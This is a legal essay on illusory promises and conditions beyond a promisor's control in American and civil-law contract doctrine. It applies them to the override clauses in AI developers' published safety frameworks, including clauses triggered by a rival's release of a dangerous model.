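# Conditions beyond the promisor's control as a cure for illusory promises

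## Illusory promises, conditions and the question about AI safety commitments

An illusory promise sounds like a promise but leaves the speaker free to perform or not. American courts do not enforce illusory promises, but they treat a promise differently if the speaker can escape it only when something outside the speaker's control happens. The distinction comes from ordinary commercial disputes, but it now bears on artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety commitments with clauses that allow them to relax those commitments. Some of those clauses depend on what a competitor does. Does such a clause leave a court or regulator more to enforce than a plain right to back out would?

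### Promise and consideration

*Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints the usual definition of a promise, from section 2 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A promise is an outward showing of intention by one person (the promisor) to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, made so that the person addressed (the promisee) has good reason to understand that the promisor has made a commitment. The test is what the promisee could reasonably understand from the promisor's words and conduct, so what the promisor privately meant is not decisive.

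Restatements are treatises in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, legal academics and practitioners founded in 1923, sets out the general principles of judge-made law, subject by subject. American Law Institute (2025) describes them as addressed mainly to courts and phrased as a judge would announce the law in a given case. According to The ALI Adviser, the drafters may propose the rule they think is better against the weight of existing decisions, as long as they give reasons. Restatements are not statutes and no court has to follow them, but many do, and American Law Institute staff had counted more than 210,000 judicial citations to them by July 2019. H2O's *Restatement (2d) of Contracts Excerpts*, part of a collection of open law casebooks, says that courts often cite them as if they were law, though some state courts have declined to adopt particular provisions. In *Relying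 on Restatements*, Balganesh (2022) thinks judges are too easily swayed by the statute-like drafting and give up some of their own lawmaking power as a result. This criticism is a reason for caution when an argument depends on the exact wording of a section or comment.

Most promises are not legally binding. In American law, an ordinary contract requires consideration, which is what each side gives or promises in exchange. H2O's *Enforceability* contrasts "I will give you my car," which promises a gift, with "I will give you my car for $10,000," which includes consideration. Consideration need not be money. In *Hamer v. Sidway*, an 1891 New York case reprinted in Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, an uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so. The uncle's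 executor argued that abstinence had only benefited the nephew, without any loss to him. The court disagreed, reasoning that the nephew had given up his legal right to smoke and drink because of the promise.

Courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair, either. Verkerke also reprints the case of a woman in occupied Greece who signed a promise to repay $2,000 for a loan of drachmas that she valued at $25. A Texas court held her to the full sum. Consideration can therefore be very small, but there must be some, and an illusory promise is the standard example of a promise that provides none.

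### "If I feel like it" and "if it rains tomorrow"

H2O's *Illusory Promises* uses the sale of a car as its example. "Give me $500 and I'll sell you my car" is a valid offer. With "if I feel like it" added, it is no longer an offer, because the seller has shown no intention to be bound. But "I will sell you my car if it rains tomorrow" is valid because the condition depends on the weather rather than the seller's choice, even though the seller may end up keeping the car and may even think rain is unlikely.

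Rain in this example is a condition, an uncertain event on which a duty to perform depends. A condition can start a duty, as the rain does, or end one. The court in *Hamer* relied on an older English case, *Shadwell v. Shadwell*, in which an uncle promised to pay his engaged nephew £150 a year until the nephew's income as a barrister reached 600 guineas. The English court held the promise binding. The uncle's duty to pay was fairly likely to end if the nephew was a capable barrister, but it would end only through the nephew's success, not because the uncle no longer wanted to pay.

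Comment e to section 2 of the Restatement distinguishes promises from statements that leave the speaker free not to perform. Judge Battaglia quotes its central sentence in *Cheek v. United Healthcare of the Mid-Atlantic, Inc.*, a 2003 decision of Maryland's highest court. Under the comment, "words of promise which by their terms make performance entirely optional" for the speaker, whatever happens and whatever else the speaker does, are not a promise. The reason follows from the definition in section 2. Someone who says "I plan to sell you my car, but I may change my mind" has reported an intention, perhaps sincerely, but has given the listener no good reason to understand that they have made a commitment.

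The comment applies only if performance is optional *whatever may happen*. If the speaker may refuse to sell when it stays dry but has to sell when it rains, performance is not optional in every case, so the comment does not cover the speaker's words.

A harder example is "I'll sell you my car if I mow the lawn tomorrow". H2O calls this probably illusory, since everything turns on what the seller feels like doing. The comment arguably points the other way, because a seller who mows the lawn has to sell, and so is no longer free to mow and keep the car. That is a restriction, if a silly one. It would be a serious restriction if the grass were a hayfield and the seller a farmer. Control over an event therefore comes in degrees: some events the promisor decides on a whim, others the promisor can bring about only at a price, and the weather is beyond anyone's reach. (Balganesh would perhaps say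 that this is parsing a comment as if a legislature had enacted it.)

### Two ways for a promise to be empty

Courts use the word "illusory" for two separate defects, and a single clause often produces both. Samuel Williston wrote in *The Law of Contracts*, a standard work in the early twentieth century, that the difficulty with illusory promises "may be twofold". The promise may be worthless as consideration for what the other side promises in return, and it may also contain nothing that the promisor could break.

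*Cheek* shows why an illusory promise is worthless as consideration. United Healthcare hired Ronnie Cheek as a sales executive under a policy that sent all employment disputes to private arbitration. The company reserved the right to change or revoke the policy at its sole discretion, at any time, with or without notice. When it eliminated his job within the year, he sued, and United asked the trial court to order arbitration. The trial court did, but Maryland's highest court reversed. As Battaglia read the clause, United could have revoked the policy even after an arbitrator had ruled against it, so its own promise to arbitrate was illusory and Cheek had received nothing for his. It didn't matter that United had never used the power, because the court looked at what the clause allowed. Cheek, the promisee, raised the point to get out of his own promise to arbitrate.

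In *Sateriale v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, the promisees were smokers who had saved certificates from packs of Camel cigarettes. The tobacco company had printed the certificates since 1991, and smokers could exchange them for merchandise from a catalogue. In October 2006 it announced that the programme would end in March 2007 and that smokers could redeem their certificates until then. According to the complaint, it immediately stopped supplying merchandise. Ten smokers sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court for the western states revived the main claims.

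The smokers had promised nothing, but they had performed by buying cigarettes and saving certificates, so it did not matter whether the company's promise could have been consideration for a promise of theirs. Judge Fisher (2012), in *Sateriale v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, thought the claim might still fail on another ground. If the company had kept an unrestricted right to end the programme at any time without notice, its promise could amount to no more than "I will if I want to", a phrase he took from the contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth, and the smokers would have had nothing to enforce. Their claim survived because, on their account, only some of the catalogues carried such a clause, and the company had given up any right to stop without notice when it announced an end date.

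The smokers had to point to conduct that would count as a breach. Under section 33 of the Restatement, a contract's terms are certain enough if they give a court a basis for deciding whether a breach has occurred and for giving a remedy. Reynolds objected that it had been free to choose which items to put in the catalogue, how many to offer and how many certificates each would require. Fisher agreed, but replied that the smokers were complaining that Reynolds had offered nothing at all for six months, and a breach of that kind is easy to identify. Because of its wide discretion, Reynolds had promised little, but its promise was not illusory.

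By the same reasoning, Williston treats a promise to give one of a thousand listed things, at the promisor's choice, as a real promise. A court could not say which thing the promisee should have received, but it could award the value of the cheapest. He thinks someone who promises to give "anything whatever" has promised nothing, because a gift worth almost nothing would satisfy the words.

The legal content of a commitment, in this sense, is the conduct that a court or regulator could find to violate it. A commitment has legal content if one can describe something the promisor might do that would break it. If the promisor has an unrestricted right to withdraw, nothing it does would break the commitment.

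When a company publishes a commitment to the world at large, what the commitment legally requires matters more than whether there was consideration for it. Readers of a policy on a website have usually given nothing for it and promised nothing back, so an ordinary contract claim is doubtful however firmly the policy is worded. Some other routes don't require an exchange. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court may enforce a promise because someone foreseeably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. A legislature can also order a company to follow its own published policy, as California has done for large AI developers. But under either route, the company must still have violated its commitment. In *Sateriale*, the smokers also sued on reliance, and Fisher held that this claim had to meet the same standard of definiteness as the contract claim and would probably fail if the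 contract claim did.

The one legal risk of a bare statement of intention is that it may be false when the company makes it. This is a narrow ground for liability. The smokers' consumer-protection claims failed in part because, by their own account, Reynolds had meant what it said for 15 years and changed its mind later.

### Safety frameworks and four forms of override

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which safeguards it will apply at which levels of AI capability. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. It also says how it will test for them and what protections it will have in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own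 the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company wrote its own framework and tied some of the commitments in it to its competitors' conduct.

A term that lets a developer lower or set aside a safeguard it has committed to is an override clause. Such clauses come in four forms, and the car seller can illustrate all of them:

1. Unconditioned override: "I will sell you my car on Friday unless I change my mind."
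2. External trigger: "I will sell you my car on Friday unless it rains on Thursday."
3. Self-judged trigger: "I will sell you my car on Friday unless I conclude that it rained on Thursday."
4. External trigger with an amendment power: "I will sell you my car on Friday unless it rains on Thursday, and I may rewrite these terms whenever I like."

A promise that the promisor can override without any condition is the easy case. According to Williston, if one party keeps an "unqualified right to cancel the bargain", no legal rights arise while both sides have yet to perform.

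The older decisions uphold a promise when the condition that releases the promisor is outside his control. Williston's examples include an agreement not to practise medicine in a certain place "unless forced to by some unforeseen circumstances", which a court enforced. The exception was vague enough to argue over, but it did not let the doctor open a surgery merely because he wanted to. Courts have also enforced promises where an outside event could end the promisor's right to cancel, a situation that falls under section 77 of the Restatement.

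A self-judged trigger is an intermediate case, because the seller doesn't control the event but does decide whether it has occurred. Williston contrasts two promises about pay. An employer who agrees to pay such wages as he wishes has promised nothing, but one who agrees to pay such wages as he considers "right and proper" has made an enforceable promise, because he must make an honest estimate in good faith. On that reasoning, a seller whose promise depends on his concluding that it rained must check and report honestly, though a breach of that duty may be hard to prove.

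An amendment power raises a different worry, since the seller could leave the rain clause intact and delete the promise around it. In a dispute between an employee named Baker and her employer, Bristol, a Missouri court held that Bristol's promise to arbitrate was illusory because Bristol could change the arbitration agreement retroactively. *Corbin on Contracts*, another leading treatise, objected to an earlier ruling of this kind, arguing that a party who changes the rules of arbitration but still offers something recognisable as arbitration is keeping its promise. Unlike Bristol, a promisor who can change the terms only for the future, and only after notice, is still bound in the meantime. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (Chin 2000), the California Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer could withdraw a policy before the stated condition for ending it had occurred.

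The same reasoning applies to an AI developer as to the seller. If the developer can override its commitment unconditionally, it can lower a safeguard at any time without breaking that commitment. If it may lower the safeguard only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, it must not do so before then, and an outsider could in principle detect a violation. It is unclear how much this condition adds in practice, because someone has to establish what the rival released, how dangerous it was, and who was entitled to decide.

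## Gurfein v. Werbelovsky: a right to cancel that an event could end

Gurfein, a buyer, ordered five cases of glass. Werbelovsky, the seller, accepted in a letter that promised shipment within three months and ended, "You have the option to cancel the above order before shipment." Gurfein never cancelled. He repeatedly demanded the glass and eventually sued for it. The seller argued that no contract existed because a buyer who may cancel at will has promised nothing, so the seller had received no consideration for his promise to sell. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court of Connecticut reversed in *Gurfein v. Werbelovsky* (1922).

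Judge Beach accepted the principle behind the defence. If one side to a sale keeps an unconditional option to cancel, he wrote, there is no contract at all, and he cited a Kentucky case between the Rehm-Zeiher and Walker companies. Murray (1933), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts Annotated with Kentucky Decisions*, summarises that case. The buyer could refuse any goods that, for any unforeseen reason, he found he could not use, and the Kentucky court held that the seller did not have to supply any. (This is hard to square with the doctor in Williston's example, whose promise survived an exception for "unforeseen circumstances". Perhaps it mattered that circumstances had to *force* the doctor to practise, while the buyer only had to find that he had no use for the goods.)

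Gurfein's option was narrower because it lasted only until shipment, and the seller chose when to ship. Beach therefore asked whether the seller had ever had a right, which the buyer could not prevent or nullify, to make the buyer take and pay for the glass. Such a right, "even for the shortest space of time", was consideration. Beach found that the seller had this right at the start, because Werbelovsky could have shipped the glass the moment he accepted the order, and Gurfein could not then have cancelled. The seller had still made a bargain, though perhaps a bad one, if he chose to limit himself to that one brief opportunity.

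This reason is rather weak on its own, since few merchants ship goods the moment they accept an order. Beach added the better reason that the contract stayed enforceable by either side until the buyer gave notice of cancellation, which he never did. The seller could have shipped on any day of the three months and claimed the price.

The buyer's promise was real because an event he did not control could end his right to cancel. That event depended on the seller rather than the weather, but this made no difference to the buyer. Nineteen later decisions cite the case, the most recent from a federal court in Alaska in 2024.

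### Choosing between performances: section 77

Someone who says "I will sell you my car or my boat" has promised alternative performances, meaning two or more courses from which the promisor may choose. Section 77 of the Restatement (Second) extends this idea to someone who says "I will sell you my car or keep it". Doing nothing is then one of the alternatives, and the question is whether including it makes the promise illusory.

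Under the text that Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints, a promise with such a choice is consideration only if it meets one of two tests. Limb (a) requires that each alternative "would have been consideration if it alone had been bargained for". Limb (b) requires that at least one alternative would have been consideration, and that there is, or appears to the parties to be, "a substantial possibility" that events will eliminate the alternatives that would not have been consideration before the promisor chooses.

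Limb (a) is the older part. Williams (1931), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*, sets out its predecessor, section 79 of the first Restatement, with notes on Missouri cases. Under section 79, a promise failed if *any* of the courses open to the promisor would have been insufficient by itself. The comment explains that a promise may include alternatives because the promisee would welcome each of them, or because the promisee wants only one and the promisor keeps another open for his own advantage. In both situations the promise is good as long as the promisor cannot perform it without doing, or giving up, something that would have been consideration.

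The illustrations show that this can require very little. In one, a seller promises to sell B the goods he has on hand, unless he decides not to sell them to anyone. He can refuse B only by selling the goods to no one, so the promise is consideration. By contrast, a man who promises either to give B a book or to pay B an undisputed debt that is already due has promised nothing new, because he can keep the promise just by paying the debt.

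Two other illustrations turn on a small change in the terms:

- A buyer agrees to take as much wheat as he chooses to order within 30 days, at $2 a bushel and up to 5,000 bushels. He has promised nothing. If he must order at least 1,000 bushels, there is a contract.
- B agrees that A may act as his agent for three years but reserves the power to cancel at any time. B's agreement is worthless as consideration. It is good if he can cancel only on 30 days' notice.

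Kentucky courts had reached similar results without much theory. According to Murray, they upheld a promise to employ a man for as long as the employer used patent rights he had assigned to it, and another to employ someone for as long as the employer stayed in business on the Ohio River. Each employer could end the job when it wished, but the first would have had to stop using the patents and the second to stop doing business on the river. The courts also accepted promises to buy whatever goods the buyer "needs", since the amount does not depend on the buyer's "want, wish or will".

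Read literally, limb (a) might save even the promise of the seller who will sell his car only if he mows the lawn, since he can keep the car only by leaving the grass uncut. A court could well call the promise illusory anyway, because the seller had given up nothing anyone would bargain for. The promise of an AI developer that could drop a safeguard only by withdrawing the model from sale would be far easier to uphold, much like that of the employer on the river.

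### The event that removes a choice

Section 79 had no equivalent of limb (b). A single worthless alternative was enough to defeat a promise, even if later events might remove that alternative. Gurfein's promise was at some risk under that wording, because one of his options was to cancel and pay nothing. His lawyer could have pointed to the need to give notice, as with the agent's 30 days, but the contract set no notice period.

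Limb (b) fits Gurfein's case much better. He could take the glass and pay for it, which was good consideration, or cancel, which was worth nothing to the seller. Shipment would eliminate the option to cancel, and because the seller could ship on any day within three months, there was a substantial possibility that this would happen before Gurfein decided.

Limb (b)'s requirement is stricter than the one Beach applied, because a chance that lasts only for "the shortest space of time" is hardly a substantial possibility. If the seller had been allowed to ship only at the moment of acceptance, there would still have been a contract under Beach's first reason, but probably not under limb (b).

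The limb works because a promisor who loses one alternative has to perform another. In the Massachusetts case *Edward G. Acker, Inc. v. Rittenberg*, the defendant agreed that if he got possession of a garage within a year, he would either lease it to the plaintiff company or pay it $4,000. He got possession and leased the garage to someone else. The court held that he owed the $4,000 because he had made the lease to the plaintiff impossible. That defendant removed the alternative himself, whereas in *Gurfein* the seller could remove the buyer's option to cancel by shipping the glass, but the buyer would likewise then have to pay.

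### Conditional promises: section 76

A person who promises to sell a car if it rains has no choice to make before or after the rain, so the example does not need this analysis. According to Williams, the first Restatement generally treated a conditional promise as being as good as an absolute one. The promise could be consideration even though the condition might never occur and the promisor could then do nothing without breaking it. That possibility alone did not disqualify the promise. The Supreme Court of New Mexico took the same view in *Chappell v. McMillan* (1910). Williston explains that the condition might occur, and by accepting that chance the promisor has given something.

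In a 1910 Missouri case in Williams's notes, the court upheld a contract for a printer to produce one catalogue for a customer, and later ones too if the printer charged no more than other responsible firms. Whether the contract covered the later catalogues therefore depended partly on what the printer's competitors charged.

Section 76 of the Restatement (Second) keeps the general rule with two limits. One is that a conditional promise is not consideration if the promisor knows, when making it, that the condition cannot occur. For example, "I will sell you my car if it rained here yesterday" is not consideration if the speaker knows it did not rain.

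Section 76 also covers promises conditioned on the promisor's own performance. "I will sell you my car if I buy a new one" is conditional in form, but the seller can avoid selling by not buying. Section 76 treats this as a choice of alternatives governed by section 77, unless the seller has also promised to buy the new car. Without this rule, anyone could avoid section 77 by rewriting a free choice as a condition.

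Many conditions are partly within the promisor's control. In *Di Bennedetto v. Di Rocco*, a buyer could cancel only if he was unable to pay, which he could influence. In *Mattei v. Hopper*, the promisor judged an outside event for himself, and the court relied on his duty to judge in good faith.

### A trigger that frees the promisor

The event in *Gurfein* has the opposite effect from an external trigger in an AI developer's override clause. The buyer in *Gurfein* started out free to cancel, and shipment would have ended that freedom. The developer starts out bound to keep a safeguard and gains the choice to drop it when the trigger occurs, such as when a rival releases a dangerous model. Limb (b) covers events that may eliminate a worthless alternative, so it and *Gurfein* are poor authority for the idea that this kind of trigger cures an illusory promise.

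The difference is hard to see in the car seller's promise because that promise includes dates. A seller who says "I will sell you my car on Friday unless it rains on Thursday" has no way out once Thursday has stayed dry. With some stretching, one could say that the dry Thursday eliminated the alternative of keeping the car, and that limb (b) applies after all. A safety framework usually has no such cutoff date. A rival might release a dangerous model next week or in three years, so the developer could be freed from its commitment at any time.

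An external trigger is therefore better understood as part of a conditional promise. The developer promises to keep the safeguard as long as no rival has done the specified thing. Such a promise is consideration under section 76 if the condition is not the developer's own performance and the developer does not know that a rival has already done the specified thing.

*Gray v. Gardner*, an 1821 Massachusetts case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Performance and Non-Performance*, has this structure. The defendants had promised to pay a sum of money, but the promise would become void if a certain quantity of oil arrived at certain ports between two fixed dates. The court held that the defendants had to prove the oil had arrived, and that a ship had not "arrived" until it was moored. If a court treated an AI developer the same way, the developer would have to prove what its rival had released. But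 a dispute over a private debt is only a loose guide to a regulator's case, where a statute may settle who has to prove what.

The table below applies both sections to the four forms of override. Both are rules about consideration, and a published policy may not need consideration to have legal effect, but they are also a good test of whether the developer has committed itself to anything.

| Form of override | Section 76: conditional promise | Section 77: choice of alternatives | Result |
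|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned override | There is no outside event to consider | Fails limb (a), because the developer may simply drop the safeguard; fails limb (b) unless some event could end that right | Illusory |
| External trigger | Good, unless the developer knows that the trigger has already occurred | Not needed; limb (b) concerns events that take a choice away | Binding until the trigger occurs |
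| Self-judged trigger | Good if the developer must judge honestly | If it may conclude whatever it likes, fails in the same way as an unconditioned override | Depends on the duty to judge honestly |
| External trigger with an amendment power | The trigger by itself is good | The power to rewrite is a further alternative, and a worthless one if the developer can use it at once and without notice | Depends on the limits of the power to rewrite |

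Limb (b) could in theory save a promise that is subject to an unconditioned override. Suppose a developer may drop a safeguard at will until a regulator approves the model, but must keep it after that. This is the bargain in Gurfein, with approval in place of shipment. If approval is a substantial possibility, the developer has promised something, even though it is free to drop the safeguard for now.

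For the amendment power, the useful comparison is the agency agreement that B could cancel only on 30 days' notice.

### When the event has already happened

A condition may concern something that has already happened, though neither side knows it. Williston describes a sale of land for a lump sum, in which both sides believed the land contained a certain number of acres. They agreed that the seller would reduce the price for each missing acre and the buyer would pay more for each extra one. A survey found extra acres. The seller's promise to reduce the price could therefore never have cost him anything, and the buyer could argue that he had received nothing for his own promise. The court still made the buyer pay for the extra land.

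In another of Williston's cases, several heirs who did not yet know what the will contained agreed to divide the estate evenly. The will left some of them less than an equal share. Those heirs had given up nothing by agreeing, but the agreement still bound the heirs who had been left more.

Williston thinks these decisions are right, because a risk is just as real to people who do not know the answer as it is when the event is still to come. He requires that a reasonable person with the facts known at the time would have thought the promisor might have to give something up, so it is not enough that the parties themselves saw a sacrifice. Similarly, under limb (b) of section 77, a possibility that only *appears* substantial to the parties is enough.

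This could matter for a safety commitment that depends on a competitor. Suppose a developer promises to keep a safeguard until a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, and a rival has already done so without anyone noticing how dangerous its model is. On Williston's view, the developer has made a real promise, although it may lower the safeguard once the danger is discovered. If the developer knew about the dangerous release when it published the commitment, the case falls under the limit in section 76, because the developer promised to act only until an event that it knew had already happened. An outsider could not tell the two commitments apart by reading them, so the relevant evidence would be the developer's own records of what it knew about its rivals.

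### Eisenberg's objection: a chance is worth something

Eisenberg (1982), in *The Principles of Consideration*, rejects the assumption made so far that a party who receives an illusory promise receives nothing, and thinks courts should abandon the illusory promise doctrine. In his view, courts treat these deals as failed exchanges of one promise for another, when many are successful exchanges of a promise for the act of giving someone a chance.

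His example is a confident law student with mediocre grades who offers to work for a well-known Washington firm for a year at $12,000, a third of its normal starting salary. The firm may change its mind before he starts and may dismiss him at any time afterwards. The firm accepts, but he leaves for another job after three months, and the firm sues. Under the illusory-promise doctrine, his promise does not bind him because the firm promised him nothing.

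Eisenberg would hold the student to the year. If the firm had paid $500 for his promise, it would clearly be binding, and the chance to prove himself may have been worth much more to him than that. By promising, he also showed the firm how confident he was, much as a money-back guarantee gives customers information about a product, and he gave the firm a reason to take a risk on him. Even Williston, whom Eisenberg quotes against the doctrine, admitted that a seller is often so eager for an order that he will gladly bind himself while the buyer stays free.

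Eisenberg lists *Gurfein* among the decisions that rejected the illusory-promise defence on "flimsy if not specious grounds". This criticism seems fair when applied to the argument that the seller might have shipped at the instant of acceptance, but less fair to Beach's other reason, that the seller could have shipped on any day for three months. On Eisenberg's own approach, Gurfein should still win, for the simpler reason that the seller offered the right to cancel in order to get an order.

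He also argues that other rules have made some of the Restatement's illustrations outdated. The seller who offers up to 5,000 bushels at a fixed price for 30 days has in effect promised to keep an offer open. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which American states base their sales law, makes such a promise binding without consideration if the seller is a merchant and puts it in a signed writing.

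He concedes that some people who receive an illusory promise were not bargaining for a chance, because a fast talker had convinced them that they were getting a real commitment. He would let courts deal with them through unconscionability, the doctrine that allows a court to refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain. He thinks most of the cases involve merchants, who know what they are getting. *Cheek* does not fit this account well. An employee who accepts the company's arbitration policy along with a job is not obviously buying a chance that the company will choose to arbitrate. Asking whether the company's promise committed it to anything seems a more direct way to protect him than asking whether someone misled him.

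A more basic reply, which does not require rejecting Eisenberg's theory of bargains, is that only one side ends up with a claim. In his example the firm can sue the student, but the student could not have sued the firm if it had withdrawn in August or dismissed him on his second day, because he had agreed that it could do either. Eisenberg explains why someone who gives a definite promise in return for a chance should have to keep it, but he does not show that the other side's words create a duty. An AI developer with an unconditioned override is in the law firm's position. Even if its customers had knowingly paid for the chance that it would keep its safeguards, they would have received that chance and would have no claim if the developer lowered the safeguards.

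## DiBenedetto v. DiRocco: a buyer who may cancel only if he cannot pay

In March 1949 the owners of a Philadelphia property agreed to sell it to DiBenedetto for $8,500. He paid $100 on signing and had until July 1, 1951 to settle (pay the balance and take title). The contract let him cancel and get his deposit back if he "cannot make the settlement". In December 1950 his lawyers gave notice that he would settle, and in June 1951 he arrived at the trust company ready to pay. The owners did not come, and they refused to sell.

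When the buyer sued, the owners argued that they were not bound because his right to cancel meant he had never been bound. The trial court dismissed his suit for lack of "mutuality of obligation", an older name for the requirement that both sides be bound. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed in *DiBenedetto v. DiRocco* (1953). As in *Gurfein*, the buyer wanted to go through with the purchase, and the seller relied on the buyer's right to cancel as a defense.

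Chief Justice Stern held that "cannot" means inability, not unwillingness. If the owners had sued to make DiBenedetto buy, he could have defended himself only by proving that he was unable to complete the purchase. A buyer who had the money but refused to settle would therefore have broken his promise. Stern relied on little more than the word's ordinary meaning and two earlier Pennsylvania decisions, but that seems to have been enough, because reading "cannot" as "does not wish to" would in effect have let the buyer cancel at any time.

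His next argument is weaker. He thought that DiBenedetto, by giving notice that he intended to settle, had admitted that he was able to, and so had no right to cancel. But a buyer who honestly intends in December to pay for a house may be unable to pay by June.

The agreement also required DiBenedetto to give six months' notice of his intention "to exercise" it, which suggests an option, meaning a right to buy without a duty to do so. If it was an option, he could have kept silent and owed nothing, whatever "cannot" meant. Stern replied that the owners would still lose, because the $100 and the seals on the document made the option binding, and even without them DiBenedetto had exercised it before the owners tried to withdraw it. Stern's reading of "cannot" is therefore one of two independent grounds for the result.

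### Scott v. Moragues Lumber: a ship the promisor did not have to buy

Scott had more control over his condition than DiBenedetto had. According to Casebriefs' *Scott v. Moragues Lumber Co*, he offered in June 1917 to charter a particular American vessel to a lumber company if he bought it. The company accepted, and later claimed $13,000, alleging that Scott had bought the ship and chartered it to someone else.

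Scott lost at trial and argued on appeal that the agreement was void because it had depended on his own will. The Supreme Court of Alabama disagreed in *Scott v. Moragues Lumber Co* (1918). Justice Sayre wrote that a valid contract may depend on an event even if the party who later wants to escape the contract controls that event. Scott did not have to buy the ship, but once he had bought it, his obligation was the same as if the agreement had never contained the condition.

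Scott could still decide not to buy the ship, but he could no longer buy it and hire it out to a higher bidder. Sections 76 and 77 of the Restatement lead to the same result because they treat a condition of this kind as a choice between performances. His promise has the same form as that of the car seller who will sell if he mows the lawn, but a shipowner has his own reasons for buying a ship, and a lumber company would pay for the first right to hire it.

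Sayre is not entirely clear about when Scott became bound. At one point he calls the purchase a condition of any binding contract, which would suggest that Scott could have withdrawn until he bought the ship. Elsewhere he infers that the company accepted before the purchase, and says that its acceptance created a binding contract in which each promise was consideration for the other. The second account seems better, because under the first the condition would have left Scott free until he chose to meet it.

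Scott also objected that the company had never named a port for loading. Sayre answered that Scott first had to tell the company he had bought the ship. It is sensible to put this duty on a promisor who controls an event and will know of it first.

### How far beyond control an event must be

Unlike rain, each event was something the promisor could influence. DiBenedetto could have lost his money through illness or a bank failure, but he could also have chosen to spend it. Scott could have decided not to buy the ship.

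American law seems to allow the promisor some control over the event. He has still made a promise if he cannot get out merely by deciding to, or if getting out means giving up something he might well want, as Scott would have had to give up the ship. Courts deal separately with the possibility that he will later be tempted to use his control over the event.

### The prevention doctrine

Under section 245 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, a promisor must perform as if a condition had occurred if the promisor's own breach contributed materially to its failure. Lawyers call this the prevention doctrine. In one illustration, a man agrees before his wedding to pay his wife $100,000 if she survives him. Four years later he shoots her and himself. She dies instantly and he dies the next day. Her estate can claim the money, although she did not survive him.

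The doctrine applies only if the promisor committed a breach; causing the condition to fail is not enough. Scott had no duty to buy the ship, so he could have decided not to buy it without owing the lumber company anything. A promisor may breach an express term, but more often he breaches the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which section 205 attaches to contracts. That duty may require a party not to obstruct a condition, or to take active steps to bring it about. For example, an owner who must pay a builder once an architect issues a certificate may not persuade the architect to withhold it.

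A promisor who does not cooperate commits no breach if the other side accepted that risk or if the promisor had a good reason. This exception matters a good deal when the promisor is a business, since its customers can hardly expect it to give up all its own interests.

The promisee does not have to prove that the condition would otherwise have occurred, so the wife's estate need not show that she would have outlived her husband. But the doctrine does not apply if the promisor can show that the condition would have failed anyway. In one illustration, a sale of rights under a mining lease needed the approval of the Secretary of the Interior. The seller failed to support the buyer's request, and the Secretary refused. The seller is liable unless he can show that the Secretary would have refused on other grounds.

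The burden of proof on this point can decide a case. In *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc.* (1986), the condition was approval by a company board. Tenneco argued that it should bear the burden only after the plaintiffs showed that its officers had knowingly acted in bad faith. The California Court of Appeal found no authority for this and upheld the trial judge's approach under section 245.

### Duties to try

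A common example is a buyer who agrees to pay $50,000 for a house on condition that a named bank approves his mortgage application. He does not promise that the bank will approve it, but according to the Restatement's comments, a court will read into the contract a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain approval. If he makes none and the bank refuses, the seller can sue him as though the bank had approved. However, if the contract names a bank, the buyer ordinarily does not have to accept an equivalent mortgage from the seller instead.

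A Pennsylvania court considered another clause that used "cannot", this time about insurance. Francis Gross was at home recovering from an illness in October 1971 when a contractor's agent sold him aluminium siding. Gross and his wife had a line added that made the contract void if he "cannot get" disability, death and sickness insurance. He sent an insurance agent a cheque and twice turned the contractor's crew away because he had no policy yet. After some telephone calls he let them start, and they finished about a week after the contract was signed. In November he went back to work for ten days before becoming permanently disabled. In December the insurer refused to insure him.

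In *Cambria Sav. & Loan v. Estate of Gross* (1982), Judge Montemuro of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania held that Gross's widow did not have to pay, and overturned an award of $3,635.90 against her. The contract had been valid until the refusal of insurance ended the duty to pay. Montemuro relied on section 230 of the Restatement, which covers events that end a duty but keeps a promisor liable if the event results from his own breach of good faith. Nobody alleged bad faith, and the record showed that Gross had tried to get insurance. The other side suggested that he could have bought cover at a higher premium, but the insurance agent's evidence was that a disabled man without a job had no chance of getting any. The contractor had taken the risk by sending his crew when he knew about the clause.

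Together, these authorities give "cannot" a fuller meaning than Stern needed to give it. A promisor who may withdraw if he cannot do something must make a reasonable attempt to do it, and a court will look at what he did.

### Civil law: will, chance and a mixture of the two

Civil-law systems, which build their private law on a code, classify conditions directly by how much control the promisor has over them. A *potestative* condition depends on the will of the debtor, the person who owes the obligation. A *casual* condition depends on chance or on a third party, and a *mixed* condition depends partly on the debtor's will and partly on something else.

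*Article 1304-2 of the French Civil Code*, as translated by French Business Law, makes an obligation null if its condition depends solely on the debtor's will, but nobody can invoke the nullity once the debtor has performed with full knowledge of the facts. Article 1182 of the Philippine Civil Code also voids obligations whose condition depends solely on the debtor's will, and it upholds those whose condition depends on chance or a third person. It does not mention mixed conditions, so the courts have had to decide how to classify them.

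Louisiana, the one American state whose private law descends from French and Spanish codes, distinguishes conditions that start an obligation from conditions that end one. The Louisiana Legislature's *Suspensive and resolutory condition* (1984) defines a suspensive condition as one that must occur before anyone can enforce the obligation, and a resolutory condition as one that ends an obligation that is already enforceable. Article 1770, the Legislature's *Condition that depends on the whim or the will of the obligor* (1984), makes an obligation null if it has a suspensive condition that depends solely on the debtor's whim. It allows a resolutory condition that depends solely on the debtor's will, but the debtor must act in good faith in bringing it about.

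Surprisingly, this means that a promise with an unconditioned override may be valid in Louisiana. "I will apply this safeguard if I feel like it" is null, but "I will apply this safeguard until I decide to stop" looks like an obligation with a resolutory condition. On the wording of article 1770, that obligation would be valid, and the developer would have to act in good faith when deciding to stop. It is unclear how much that duty adds when the developer has reserved the decision to itself, but it gives the promisee more than the American cases on illusory promises would.

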